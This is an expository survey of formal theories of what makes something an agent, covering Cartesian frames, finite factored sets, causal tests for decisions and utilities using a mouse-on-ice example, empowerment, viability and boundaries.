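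Frames are also too easy to find. Any set of worlds, even worlds containing only gas clouds, can be put in a single row, which gives a powerless bystander, or in a single column, which gives an agent that can pick any of them. Shah uses a deliberately unnatural example, in which the earth's atmosphere "chooses" whether to trap sunlight, and the ice sheets either melt or don't. If both happen, the world is hot; if only one does, it is neutral; otherwise it is cool. The atmosphere can ensure that the world is at least neutral by trapping sunlight, and can prevent it from being hot by not doing so. It controls nothing, because either option may lead to a neutral world. But if the description of each world also includes whether the atmosphere trapped sunlight, the atmosphere controls that.

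Perhaps a real agent must both control and observe something non-trivial. This would exclude the weather in the second version of the umbrella problem, since the weather can't respond to what the walker does. But it would also exclude the walker in the first version, who has to choose without seeing the weather, and it would include some things that aren't agents. Suppose we treat the flame of the gas grill as free to follow any rule that sets its height from the knob's position. With four positions and four heights there are 256 such rules, so the matrix has 256 rows and four columns. The flame would then count as observing the knob and controlling its own height. In reality the flame follows one rule and can't choose another, but we would have to know this before writing down the rows.

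Requiring independence doesn't rule out divisions like the one that contained the invented agent Carol either. Independence here means that every row of a frame combines with every column, much as stit theory requires every agent's options to be compatible with every other agent's.

Shah warns readers not to expect the theory to show how to find agents inside a neural network, and notes that it can't be applied directly to deterministic physical laws. If someone already treats part of the world as capable of choosing, a frame describes the situation from that part's point of view. Similarly, probability theory helps a gambler work out what follows from the odds on each horse but doesn't supply the odds.

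This is a good defence of the theory, which can determine what a given agent controls and observes without assuming anything about what it wants. Shah also welcomes the theory as a precise way to compare different boundaries between agent and environment, which people working on AI safety had long discussed without a precise way to compare them. But the theory assumes free choice, so it can't define what an agent is.

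### Finite factored sets

Garrabrant's next theory starts without a division between agent and environment. It uses *partitions*, which divide a set into non-overlapping parts, as Garrabrant explained to Daniel Filan in *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021). One can think of a partition as a question, with one part for each answer. A *factorisation* of a set S is a collection B of these questions for which every combination of answers picks out exactly one element of S. Each question must have more than one possible answer. If S is finite, the pair (S, B) is a *finite factored set*.

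The four worlds of the first umbrella problem can be factorised into "Is it raining?" and "Does the walker have an umbrella?", or into "Is it raining?" and "Does having an umbrella match the weather?". In the first factorisation, whether the umbrella matches the weather is derived from the weather and whether she has an umbrella. In the second, whether she has an umbrella is derived from the weather and the match. Choosing a factorisation therefore means choosing which facts the others are derived from.

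Each combination of answers in a factored set corresponds to a different element, whereas a frame can assign the same world to several combinations of option and environment. The meteor problem has four options and three environments, so it needs a set of 12 elements. Which of the five worlds results is a further question about this set, and the answer is m for four of the 12 elements.

Garrabrant developed the theory mainly to deal with agents who predict the results of their own choices. Filan gives the example of a Go player who chooses a move because of what she expects to happen next. If we treat her expectation as an effect of what actually happens, we get a loop, because what happens also depends on her move. Garrabrant suggests treating the expectation as a coarse description of what happens. In a factored set, a coarser description is never later than a more detailed one, so there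 may be no loop.

In this theory, a question about what someone chooses can represent an agent. An agent is part of a larger one, as a member is part of a team, if we learn nothing more about the world from the member's choice once we know what the team did. This condition is symmetric, since it stays the same if we swap the member and the world. Filan found that strange, and asked whether restricting which questions count as agents would break the symmetry. Garrabrant replied that one could add a restriction, but he saw no good reason to, since part of the aim was to avoid deciding what counts as an agent.

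Garrabrant also admitted to being more confused about how to define agents than before. Garrabrant usually favoured defining agency as a kind of time travel, in which the future affects the past through the agent's modelling and optimisation. For example, someone drives to the shop because of the meal they are going to eat. This definition would exclude the rain, but it relies on optimisation, which neither theory had needed until then. It also fits badly with factored sets, which are supposed to describe the real order of time. Factored sets allow more than one order of time, so an agent might be something whose internal order of time differs from that of physics, but Garrabrant called this way of saving the definition "a vague hope".

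## Can an agent be recognised by how its behaviour would change if its actions had different effects?

Someone driving to a shop for a meal would stay at home if they knew that the shop had closed, whereas a car whose handbrake had slipped would roll towards the shop anyway. The drive depends on the general fact that going to the shop leads to a meal, and the driver would act differently on learning that this fact had changed, so we can describe the difference without saying that the future affects the past. Kenton and colleagues use this difference to define an agent as a system whose policy would change if its actions affected the world differently.

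The definition develops Dennett's idea that agents act for reasons. A firm that sets a price because it expects customers to pay it would change the price if it learned that they had become more price-sensitive. Cybernetics, the study of feedback and control, already defined agents as systems that adapt their behaviour to achieve an objective. Kenton and colleagues drop the objective from the definition and use experiments instead.

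### A mouse on the ice

The main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses to go left or right (D). The floor is icy, so with probability p = 0.75 the mouse ends up on the side it chose, and otherwise it slips to the opposite side. X is the square where it ends up. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left, and the mouse can't see where it is. U is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

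A mouse that goes right can succeed in two ways. It can arrive on the right when the cheese is there, or slip to the left when the cheese is there:

$$P(U = 1 \mid \text{right}) = pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70$$

Going left succeeds in the remaining 30% of cases. The better direction depends on both the ice and the cheese:

| Ice (p) | Cheese (q) | Success going right | Success going left | What an informed mouse does |
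|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 70% | 30% | Goes right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 30% | 70% | Goes left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 30% | 70% | Goes left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 70% | 30% | Goes right |

An ordinary structural causal model of this scene has two arrows, from D to X and from X to U. The arrows would be the same for a brick sliding across the ice. To represent the mouse's readiness to switch, Kenton and colleagues give each ordinary variable a *mechanism variable*, which stands for the rule that determines the ordinary variable's value. Here, $\tilde{X}$ is how slippery the ice is (p), $\tilde{U}$ is where the cheese tends to be (q), and $\tilde{D}$ is the mouse's policy. A model with both kinds of variable is called a *mechanised* structural causal model.

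Scientists usually assume that mechanisms are independent of each other. For example, the way temperature depends on altitude is the same in a flat country as in a mountainous one. Agents break this assumption because their policies depend on how the rest of the world works. In the mouse's case, $\tilde{X}$ and $\tilde{U}$ both affect $\tilde{D}$. These arrows run in the opposite direction to those between the ordinary variables, where the mouse's choice affects its position, which affects whether it gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues note that this reversal closely matches Garrabrant's idea of time travel.

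### How to inform a mouse

The mouse will switch only if it knows that something has changed. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023), which developed mechanised models of games, therefore distinguishes two kinds of intervention. Players can adapt to a *pre-policy* intervention, because it happens before they choose their policies, but not to a *post-policy* intervention, which happens afterwards.

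In one example, a firm's hiring system has data on whether applicants have been to university but not on whether they are hard-working. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 by rejecting a hard worker. Suppose it hires only graduates, and then the government sends everyone to university. If a fifth of applicants are hard-working, the firm will hire everyone under its old rule and lose an average of 1 per applicant. A firm that knew about the change would realise that degrees no longer distinguished hard workers from lazy ones, and would do better to reject everyone, losing an average of only 0.2 per applicant.

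An experimenter who made only post-policy interventions, which happen after an agent has chosen its policy, could never tell an agent from a rock, because neither would respond. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) also covers cases in between, by letting each player respond only to the interventions it can see.

One can tell a firm about a change, but a mouse has to learn about it from experience. Kenton and colleagues suggest putting the mouse on the ice repeatedly so that it can learn from earlier trials. A change to a mechanism, such as placing the cheese on the left in most trials, stays in force throughout, so the mouse can adapt to it. A change to an ordinary variable, such as pushing the mouse to the left, affects a single trial after the mouse has finished learning. The experimenter measures the mouse's policy by watching many trials once its behaviour has settled.

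They use a simple learning program to show how this repetition produces arrows between mechanisms. The program repeatedly picks one of several slot machines, and its policy in the second round depends on which machine it picked in the first and what it won. If we leave the events of the first round out of the model and keep only the rules, a direct arrow runs from the payout rule to the program's policy.

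### Finding the decision and the utility

The procedure for finding agents has two stages. In the first, the experimenter identifies which variables affect which others. To test whether W affects V, the experimenter holds every other variable fixed, changes W, and checks whether V changes, then repeats this for every pair of variables, including mechanisms, and for every way of fixing the rest. With p fixed at 0.75, moving the cheese makes the mouse switch sides, so there is an arrow from $\tilde{U}$ to $\tilde{D}$. Changing the ice with the cheese fixed also makes the mouse switch sides, so there is an arrow from $\tilde{X}$ to $\tilde{D}$. Training the mouse to go left changes neither the ice nor where the cheese tends to be, so there are no arrows from $\tilde{D}$ to $\tilde{X}$ or $\tilde{U}$.

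These arrows don't yet show what the mouse is after, because it responds to the ice as well as to the cheese. The experimenter has to cut some of the connections between ordinary variables, and does so by changing a variable's mechanism until the variable ignores its causes:

$$P(V \mid \text{causes of } V,\ \mathrm{do}(\tilde{V} = \tilde{v})) = P(V \mid \mathrm{do}(\tilde{V} = \tilde{v}))$$

An arrow from $\tilde{W}$ to $\tilde{V}$ is *terminal* if it meets two conditions:

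- $\tilde{V}$ still responds to $\tilde{W}$ when W no longer affects anything else. This separates what the system cares about for its own sake from what is only a means.
- $\tilde{V}$ stops responding to $\tilde{W}$ when V no longer affects anything. This separates systems that respond because of what their behaviour brings about from those that respond for some other reason.

To test the arrow from the ice, the experimenter gives the mouse cheese with probability 0.9 wherever it ends up. The mouse's position no longer affects its chance of getting cheese, so it stops responding to how slippery the ice is, and the arrow fails the first condition. The arrow from the cheese, which runs from $\tilde{U}$ to $\tilde{D}$, meets that condition because U doesn't affect anything else in the model. To test the second condition, the experimenter carries the mouse to the right-hand square whichever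 way it goes. Moving the cheese now makes no difference to the mouse's policy, so the arrow meets this condition too and is terminal.

In the second stage, the experimenter labels a variable as a decision if a terminal arrow leads into its mechanism, and as a utility if a terminal arrow leads out of its mechanism. The mouse's direction is a decision and getting the cheese is a utility, while the mouse's position is neither. Decisions and utilities belong to the same agent if terminal arrows connect them, directly or through other decisions and utilities. If no mechanism responds to any other, the procedure finds no agents.

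Jørgensen and colleagues describe a game that shows how this can separate two agents. Ann and Ben each choose between the opera and a football match. If both go to the opera, Ann gets 2 and Ben gets 1. If both go to the match, Ann gets 1 and Ben gets 2. If they go to different places, neither gets anything. Each one's best policy depends on the other's, so the arrows between the mechanisms form a loop. But if we hold Ben's policy fixed, Ann doesn't respond to changes in his payoffs. If he always goes to the match, for example, she will go too, however much he enjoys her company. But if her payoff for joining him falls below zero, she will go to the opera alone. Each player's payoffs therefore have a terminal arrow to that player's own policy.

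### The rock, the thermostat and the frozen program

The rock in the pipe fails the test because no arrow leads into its mechanism. The thermostat passes only if the modeller counts the process that created it as part of the system.

Kenton and colleagues likewise count the process that trains a program as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy it produces. Suppose a program learns to play the mouse's game, ends up always going right, and then stops learning. If the cheese moves to the left, the program will still go right and its success rate will fall from 70% to 30%, although training with the cheese on the left would have taught it to go left.

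A frozen program that can see the cheese is a harder case. If it has learned to go towards the cheese, it goes left more often when the cheese is more often on the left, but its rule hasn't changed. If the ice becomes so slippery that p = 0.25, it still goes towards the cheese and succeeds 25% of the time, although going away from the cheese would succeed 75% of the time. It seems fair that this program fails the test. But suppose the program can also see a gauge that shows how slippery the ice is, and has learned to go away from the cheese when p is below one half. It now does the right thing in all four rows of the table, again without any change in its rule. It fails the test if the modeller treats the gauge as something the program observes, but passes if the modeller treats the reading as part of what sets the program's policy. The definition doesn't determine which description is right,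 and the same problem arises for a language model that works out a new plan from a message.

Foster also denies that a fixed policy is enough, but uses a different criterion: "A process has a program; an agent has a policy generator." This excludes a language model without memory and a Kubernetes operator, which is a program that manages other software by a fixed policy. It includes a system that remembers earlier conversations, pursues a user's goals and adjusts its approach in response to feedback. So for Foster, a system can be an agent even if its underlying model is frozen. Kenton and colleagues look for the source of the policy in training, but Foster's answer could also fit their definition if a modeller counted whatever the system works out while running as its policy.

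Counting the creation process as part of the agent distinguishes a rock chosen to block a pipe from one that landed there by accident, even if the two are identical. If a plumber chose the rock, a wider pipe would have led the plumber to choose a bigger one. But "the thermostat with its creation process" is a strange kind of agent. It includes meetings that took place years ago and perhaps designers who have since died, whereas most people think of an agent as something that exists now and can act.

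Another view is that adaptation happens at different speeds. In a blog post on agency and causality, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues point out that a person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may evolve warmer fur over many generations. They borrow Dennett's distinction between creatures that adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning and by learning from others. On this view, whether something adapts depends partly on how long the experimenter waits. An individual animal can't grow the fur of a species that evolved somewhere colder, just as the thermostat can't redesign itself.

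### What the correctness theorem assumes

None of the steps so far requires the mouse to maximise anything. Optimisation comes in when Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure is correct. They start with a game whose decisions, utilities and players already have labels, and prove that the procedure recovers all the labels from experiments. The proof requires five assumptions:

1. Each connected group of decisions and utilities belongs to a single agent and contains at least one of each. A decision is connected to a utility of the same agent if it affects that utility other than through another of the agent's utilities.
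2. Whatever changes the experimenter makes to the mechanisms, every agent maximises its expected utility in every situation, given what the others do. Game theorists call this playing a *best response*.
3. An agent that has several equally good policies always picks between them in the same way.
4. Only decisions have mechanisms with terminal arrows leading into them.
5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes according to any deterministic rule.

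The proof uses the best-response assumption, which is the standard picture of a rational agent. For any decision D and a utility U that it affects, the experimenter first makes U equal 1 if D is 1, and 0 if D is 0. The agent maximises U, so it picks 1. When the experimenter reverses the connection, the agent picks 0, so its policy has responded to a change in the effects of its actions. If the experimenter then cuts D off from everything it affects, all policies are equally good, and an agent that always settles ties in the same way won't switch. The arrow is therefore terminal, and the procedure labels D as a decision.

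For a single decision like the mouse's, best response is a stronger assumption than this part of the proof requires. The argument works for anything, maximiser or not, whose policy depends only on how likely each option is to lead to U, as long as swapping the options' results changes the policy. It would also cover a creature that always picked 0 in the first arrangement and 1 in the second.

Kenton and colleagues also list weaker conditions under which the procedure will find every real decision, although it may wrongly label other variables as decisions too. The model must include the agent's utility or a variable on the causal path to it, and the agent must care about that variable enough for it to shape the agent's behaviour. The experimenter must be able to make changes that alter the agent's optimal policy, and the agent must be able to respond to them. The third condition still mentions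 optimality, but its purpose is to ensure that the experiment gives the agent a reason to change its behaviour.

The test could wrongly label a variable as a decision in the case of a stream that forks into two similar branches, one leading to the sea and the other ending at a dam. Water fills the dammed branch, backs up to the fork and then flows down the open one. If someone moves the dam to the other branch, the water eventually takes the opposite route. If both branches are open or both are dammed, it divides evenly. A modeller who treats the branch as D and reaching the sea as U will find a terminal arrow, so the stream passes the test. The modeller could avoid this result by treating the dam as an ordinary cause of the flow at the fork, instead of as part of the mechanism of something further downstream. That is a sensible way to model a stream, but it relies on knowing that water doesn't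 make decisions.

The fourth assumption rules out such cases by stipulation. This is legitimate in a theorem about recovering labels, but it would be circular in a definition, because one would have to know which variables are decisions before applying the test. Without that assumption, we can either accept that the stream is an agent or find some further difference between it and the mouse.

The procedure can also miss agents. Suppose Ann wants a quiet street and on some days puts out a movable speed bump. Ben chooses his route before he can see whether the bump is there, but he knows her habits and avoids her street if she often uses it. The bump on any given day doesn't affect that day's noise, since Ben has already chosen, but Ann's policy does, because Ben adapts to it. The procedure holds Ben's policy fixed while it tests Ann's, which makes the bump useless to her. Kenton and colleagues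 found that, in a case with this structure, the procedure labels a decision as a chance event. This kind of case violates the first assumption, as does one in which two agents share the same utility.

The published claims have become more cautious. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, describe a method for discovering agents, given a set of variables and certain assumptions. MacDermott and colleagues write that if one mechanism adapts to another, the first "may" belong to a decision. They give necessary and sufficient conditions only for ideal game-theoretic players.

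### Mice that adapt badly

The test doesn't mention maximising, so something should be able to pass it while doing badly. This is easy to check by comparing four mice with different habits. All four know how slippery the ice is and where the cheese tends to be, and p stays at 0.75.

| Habit | Cheese mostly on the right (q = 0.9) | Cheese mostly on the left (q = 0.1) | When its direction makes no difference | Is its direction a decision? |
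|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the direction more likely to lead to cheese | Goes right, succeeds 70% of the time | Goes left, succeeds 70% of the time | Always goes left | Yes |
| Picks the direction less likely to lead to cheese | Goes left, succeeds 30% of the time | Goes right, succeeds 30% of the time | Always goes left | Yes |
| Picks each direction in proportion to its chance of success | Goes right 70% of the time, succeeds 58% | Goes left 70% of the time, succeeds 58% | Goes each way half the time | Yes |
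| Heads for the side where the cheese usually is | Goes right, succeeds 70% of the time | Goes left, succeeds 70% of the time | Still heads for the cheese | No |

The contrary mouse in the second row responds as badly as possible, yet the test gives it the same labels as the cheese-lover in the first row. Its direction is a decision and getting the cheese is a utility. The label "utility" is therefore misleading, because it only means that the mouse's policy depends on how its actions affect U, not whether the mouse wants the cheese or wants to avoid it. This is the anti-rational reading again, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't rule it out.

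The contrary mouse could be described as a maximiser that assigns a utility of 1 to going hungry, so the proportional mouse is a better example of adaptation without optimisation. If a utility function depends only on whether the proportional mouse gets the cheese, its mixed behaviour is optimal only when both results have the same value. Otherwise, always going the same way would be better. The mouse still adapts its behaviour because of what its actions bring about.

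The last mouse does as well as the cheese-lover under ordinary conditions but fails the test. If the experimenter carries it to the right-hand square whatever it does, it still runs towards wherever the cheese tends to be. Its response doesn't depend on whether it can affect the outcome, so it violates the second condition for a terminal arrow. Similarly, a gambler may throw dice harder when a high number would win, despite knowing that this makes no difference. The test classifies a variable in a model rather than the whole person. In a model of the dice game, the strength of the throw would then not count as a decision, but the size of the bet might.

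Unlike a definition based on optimisation, the test therefore excludes successful habits that don't depend on whether they have any effect, and includes systems that use their influence badly. It also sets no minimum size for the change in behaviour. A mouse whose chance of going right rises from 49% to 51% when the cheese moves there passes as clearly as one that always switches, provided that its response stops when its direction makes no difference.

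MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring the degree of adaptation, including how quickly a system adapts, how well, and to how many kinds of change. For how well it adapts, they mention *regret*, the gap between its performance and the best possible. The cheese-lover has no regret, the proportional mouse has 12 percentage points and the contrary mouse has 40. But these figures are correct only if success means getting the cheese. If the contrary mouse wants to avoid the cheese, it has no regret. Judging how well a system adapts therefore requires knowing which results it prefers, although detecting adaptation does not.

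### Leaving the kind of rationality open

The mice that do badly can still be rational in some looser sense, which mechanised models can express with a *rationality relation*. Hammond and colleagues define this as a relation that gives the policies an agent might adopt in each context, meaning each setting of all the other mechanisms. It must allow at least one policy in every context, and it may allow several, since agents may be indifferent between them. The most familiar rationality relation is best response, but an agent may instead settle for any policy within some margin ε of the highest expected utility. A margin of 0.15 would allow the proportional mouse, whose success rate is 0.12 below the best, but a margin of 0.1 would not. Hammond and colleagues also mention agents that always act at random or that minimise their expected utility, though they concede that it would be hard to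 call such behaviour rational.

Jørgensen and colleagues use these relations to define an agent. Let $\tilde{S}$ be a mechanism, and let $\mathcal{F}_{\tilde{S}}(\tilde{c})$ be the policy it takes in context $\tilde{c}$. Given a rationality relation $\mathcal{R}$ and a utility function $\mathcal{U}$, $\tilde{S}$ is an $(\mathcal{R}, \mathcal{U})$-agent if its policy is always among those that $\mathcal{R}$ allows:

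$$\mathcal{F}_{\tilde{S}}(\tilde{c}) \in \mathcal{R}_{\tilde{S}}(\tilde{c}) \quad \text{for every context } \tilde{c}$$

If $\mathcal{R}$ is best response, the allowed policies are those that maximise the expected value of $\mathcal{U}$ in that context.

The utility here is a function of the model's variables, not a variable itself. Jørgensen and colleagues explain this choice with two agents who both care about the number of bicycles in the world, one wanting more and the other fewer. If each agent's utility were a separate variable, the two variables would be linked by logic instead of by cause and effect. Their approach also makes explicit that the contrary mouse can be described either as an agent that maximises a utility for going hungry or as one that minimises a utility for getting the cheese. Both descriptions fit all of its possible behaviour equally well.

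The definition is relative to the chosen relation and utility, so anything can qualify under some choice of them, such as a constant utility or a relation that allows every policy. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a *non-trivial* agent as one whose policy actually differs between at least two contexts:

$$P_{\tilde{c}}(S \mid \text{causes of } S) \neq P_{\tilde{c}'}(S \mid \text{causes of } S) \quad \text{for some } \tilde{c}, \tilde{c}'$$

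The rock and the frozen program don't count as non-trivial agents, because their rules are the same in every context. An agent that would adapt if it had a reason to doesn't count either if its best policy is the same in every context the model allows. For example, if going right were always the best way to reach the cheese, an agent that wanted cheese would be indistinguishable from a brick that slid to the right.

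A policy can change for reasons unrelated to its consequences. A mouse that runs towards the cheese even when it can't affect where it ends up has a policy that varies with the context. If its utility is constant, every policy is a best response, so the mouse formally counts as a non-trivial agent relative to that utility. Requiring the policy to vary excludes only things like a rock, which behaves the same way in every context.

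Kenton and colleagues' second condition would exclude this mouse, because its response continues when its direction has no effect. Adding that condition to the requirement of a changing policy would give a definition that needs neither a utility function nor a rationality relation. Under this definition, a system is an agent if its policy responds to what its actions would bring about, and stops responding when they would bring about nothing. The contrary mouse and the proportional mouse would count as agents. The stream would still count too, unless the modeller had already decided that the dam is one of the ordinary causes of its flow.

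## Can choices be found in a physical model before any agent has been named?

Kenton and colleagues' test needs variables that somebody has already picked out, such as the mouse's direction and the slipperiness of the ice. A physical model like the Game of Life has only cells and a rule for updating them. A glider has no variable of its own, because it occupies different cells at different times.

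Biehl and Polani (2017), in *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns*, define actions without mentioning goals. Their worlds consist of variables that change in steps. Each variable's value depends on the values at the previous step, possibly with some randomness. A *pattern* is an assignment of values to some of the variables at one or more times, such as the full history of a glider. The theorist decides separately which patterns count as *entities*.

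Biehl's thesis proposes a criterion for entities, which is that every part must make every other part more probable. Half a soap bubble hardly ever exists without the other half, whereas a monkey's leg does little to raise the probability of a piece of tree trunk. Formally, a pattern $x_O$ is an entity if it is more probable than it would be if its parts were independent, however one divides it:

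$$\min_{\delta} \log_2 \frac{p(x_O)}{\prod_{b \in \delta} p(x_b)} > 0$$

Here δ ranges over all ways of dividing the pattern into two or more parts. Soap bubbles meet this condition, so an entity need not be an agent.

### When a pattern acts

In these worlds the rule makes everything happen, so Biehl and Polani can't use the usual idea of an action as something that an individual makes happen. They start instead from how events look to others. People tend to call an event an action when it comes from something whose workings they can't see or follow, such as a brain. The Romans attributed lightning to a god, but few people do now that physics explains it. Biehl and Polani look for events that nothing in an entity's surroundings, however clever, could predict.

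An entity $x_A$ *acts* at time t if another possible history contains an entity $y_B$ that meets three conditions:

$$A_t = B_t, \qquad x_{V_t \setminus A_t} = y_{V_t \setminus A_t}, \qquad x_{A_{t+1}} \neq y_{B_{t+1}}$$

$A_t$ and $B_t$ are the variables that the two entities occupy at time t, and $V_t$ is the set of all variables at that time. In words, the entities occupy the same place, their surroundings are identical, and one step later the entities differ in their values or in which variables they occupy. For example, two gliders heading in opposite directions can fill the same square of an otherwise empty grid, so each acts by moving.

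Biehl's smallest example is a world of two bits, one above the other, which start at random and never change. The pattern "the top bit is 0 at the first step and at the second" has probability ½. Each of its two parts also has probability ½, and the pattern counts as an entity because its probability is greater than their product, ¼. A pattern made of one value from each bit is not an entity, because the bits are independent. Suppose the bottom bit is 1. In one possible history the top bit stays at 0, and in another it stays at 1. The surroundings are the same but the next step is different, so the top bit acts in both histories, even though it never changes.

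By the same reasoning, the rock in the pipe acts at every moment by keeping its size, provided that it could have been a different size from the start. A thermostat with a fixed setting never acts if its next state depends only on the temperature of the room, because identical surroundings then always lead to the same next state. Biehl and Polani prove that when an agent always occupies the same variables, it can act at time t if and only if

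$$H(M_{t+1} \mid E_t) > 0$$

where $M_{t+1}$ is the agent's next state, $E_t$ is its present environment, and H measures how uncertain the first remains, on average, to someone who knows the second. The constant bit scores 1 and the thermostat 0. So the definition captures independence from the surroundings, which people do associate with agency, but which a rock has in abundance.

Two environments count as different *perceptions* for an entity if they give it different probabilities of continuing in each possible way. By this definition, a thermostat perceives whether the room is cold, and a bit that never changes perceives nothing. An entity can act and perceive at the same step, but the definitions don't require its actions to be related to its perceptions.

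Random events are also a problem, because they are unpredictable from any surroundings and so would count as actions if they belonged to an entity. Biehl and Polani rely on the choice of entities to exclude such events. Biehl tested this by adding noise to the two bits. At each step, both bits kept their values with probability 0.97, and otherwise the pair changed to one of the other three combinations. The criterion for entities then admitted two patterns that were identical at one step, in identical surroundings, and differed at the next only because of the noise, so both counted as acting.

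Biehl considers four responses: requiring an entity's present state to influence its next one, finding a stricter criterion for entities, accepting the result as merely unintuitive, or adding goal-directedness, which would tie actions to perceptions. All have problems. The first makes it unclear why one should look for entities before actions, and the last would reintroduce goals. Biehl and Polani never meant to exclude goals entirely, and they regard an agent as something that acts, perceives and pursues goals.

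### Counting what a system could bring about

The constant bit acts without affecting anything else. *Empowerment* measures how much difference a system's actions could make. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, observe that players of the board game Othello do better when they keep many moves open, and that money and social status are also useful because they give people more options. Simply counting actions is not enough, since two actions may have the same result and one action may have several. They therefore treat the world as a communication channel, with the system's actions as the signal sent and its later sensor readings as the signal received. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel:

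$$\mathfrak{E}_n = \max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n; S_{t+n})$$

$A^n$ is a sequence of n actions starting at time t, $S_{t+n}$ is the sensor reading afterwards, and I is the average number of bits the reading provides about the actions. The maximum is over all ways of picking the actions at random.

If every sequence of actions has a certain result, empowerment is just the base-2 logarithm of the number of results that the sensor can tell apart. Take a robot in a corridor of three cells that can go left, go right or stay. From the middle, its three actions lead to three places, so it has log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Against the left-hand wall, "left" and "stay" both leave it where it is, so only two places are possible and it has 1 bit. The figures change if we look further ahead or change the sensor:

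| What the sensor registers | From the middle | Against a wall |
|---|---|---|
| Final cell after one move | 1.58 bits | 1 bit |
| Final cell after two moves | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits |
| Every cell visited in two moves | 2.81 bits | 2.32 bits |
| Whether it touches a wall after one move | 1 bit | 1 bit |

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses a measure like the one in the third row, which counts a person's influence over the whole course of events. The choice of sensor matters just as much outside corridors. Klyubin and colleagues point out that turning a page with the left or the right hand has the same result if one sees only which page is open, but different results if one also feels one's hands.

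Empowerment is lower when actions have uncertain results. The mouse on the ice reaches the side it chose three times out of four, so it has only 0.19 bits of influence over where it ends up. The figure is the same for the mouse that seeks the cheese, the contrary mouse that avoids it, and a mouse that always goes right, because empowerment depends on a system's options, not on which one it selects or whether it adapts. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) treats empowerment as a property of the connection between a body and its environment, which the controller inside may use well or badly.

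The maximum in the formula is only part of the theorist's calculation and does not mean that the system optimises anything. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject, explains that the probabilities that achieve the maximum are not those with which the system acts. If a system tries to increase its empowerment, however, it does have an objective. Klyubin and colleagues had this use in mind when they introduced empowerment as a "universal utility function" that might guide animals or evolution. On their hypothesis, a species living in total darkness would tend to lose its eyes unless it could produce a flash it could see.

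Empowerment has a more basic problem as a way of finding agents, because someone must first say which variable is the actuator. Suppose a circuit lights a lamp whenever a coin lands heads. If we call the coin an actuator and the lamp a sensor, the coin has 1 bit of empowerment, as much as the robot against the wall. The formula measures how much someone with complete control over the coin could affect the lamp, but not whether anyone has that control. Klyubin and colleagues illustrate their definition with an agent that has "free will", meaning that its actions don't depend on the state of the rest of the system, but they assume this rather than look for it in the model.

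### Agents that can keep going

Tsiokos (2026), in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, tries to exclude such cases by requiring an agent to be something that can last. The title refers to six mechanisms that, on Tsiokos's theory, produce large-scale objects out of small-scale events. An agent must meet three conditions:

- It can stay within a set of safe states, using only actions it can afford.
- It remains recognisably the same kind of thing when one describes it coarsely and ignores its inner details.
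- Its affordable actions give it some empowerment over the world outside.

The first condition uses a *viability kernel*. To find it, one starts with all the safe states and removes any state from which every available action might lead outside the set. Removing states may leave others without a safe action, so one repeats the step until there are no more to remove. In the corridor, suppose that the left-hand cell is a pit. The middle and right-hand cells stay in the set because the robot can stay put. If the floor is so icy that every action in the middle cell might end in the pit, the middle cell is removed. If the robot might also slide from the right-hand cell to the middle whatever it does, the right-hand cell is removed too, and the kernel is empty.

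Tsiokos tried the conditions on a simulated system that moves around a ring. Noise can damage the system, and it can use a budget to repair itself. To test the second condition, he started from each coarse description with the hidden damage randomised, noted which description was most common two steps later, and checked whether repeating the process changed the answer. Repeating it changed the answer for every description when the system couldn't repair itself, and for none when it could. In another experiment, he counted only undamaged states with some budget left as safe. The kernel ranged from 56 states to none as he varied the risk of damage and how much of the budget repairs used.

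Tsiokos also checked for false positives. A system with only one available action had no empowerment, however much it moved. In a case like the coin and the lamp, an outside schedule determined what happened next. Treating the schedule as the system's action gave 1 bit, and treating it as part of the surroundings gave the correct 0. He could tell which model was correct because he had built the system. He acknowledges that his method assumes the list of actions rather than discovering it.

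The first condition requires only that some sequence of actions the system can take would keep it safe, whether or not it takes them. A thermostat with crossed wires, which heats a hot room, has the same viability kernel and the same empowerment as one that works. Only the second condition depends on what the system does, and the modeller supplies the policy for that test.

### A boundary that its owner preserves

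In *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022), Andrew Critch describes living systems as making decisions, although he considers many of them "not very agentic". He defines a living system as a part of the world with an inside, which he calls its viscera (V), and a boundary that separates the inside from the environment (E). The boundary has an active part (A), through which the system affects the environment, and a passive part (P), through which the environment affects the system. The inside and the boundary must together carry out a decision process that actually preserves all these features, including the process itself.

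No real boundary is perfect, so Critch measures the leaks. *Infiltration* is the information that the environment gives about the system's next state beyond what its present state and boundary already give:

$$I\big((V_{t+1}, A_{t+1});\, E_t \mid V_t, A_t, P_t\big)$$

*Exfiltration* is the corresponding leak outwards. A decision rule takes the present state of V, A and P and gives probabilities for the next state of V and A. The rule fits if it predicts the system's behaviour well over some period. It can fit only if infiltration stays low and the system's own decisions don't soon make the rule false, as they would if the system destroyed itself. Critch stresses that a good fit does not mean good decisions. The rule might describe a maximiser, or a system that settles for anything good enough.

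An organism can open its boundary and still preserve its decision process. When two single-celled organisms exchange DNA, for example, each opens its boundary to the other. If each does so by its own decision rule, the rules still describe them and neither has violated the other's boundary.

Garrabrant welcomed the definition but doubted that a boundary divides neatly into active and passive parts, since the inside and the environment may both control the same part, or neither may control it. He also thought it was too early in the theory's development to treat the agent and the environment differently.

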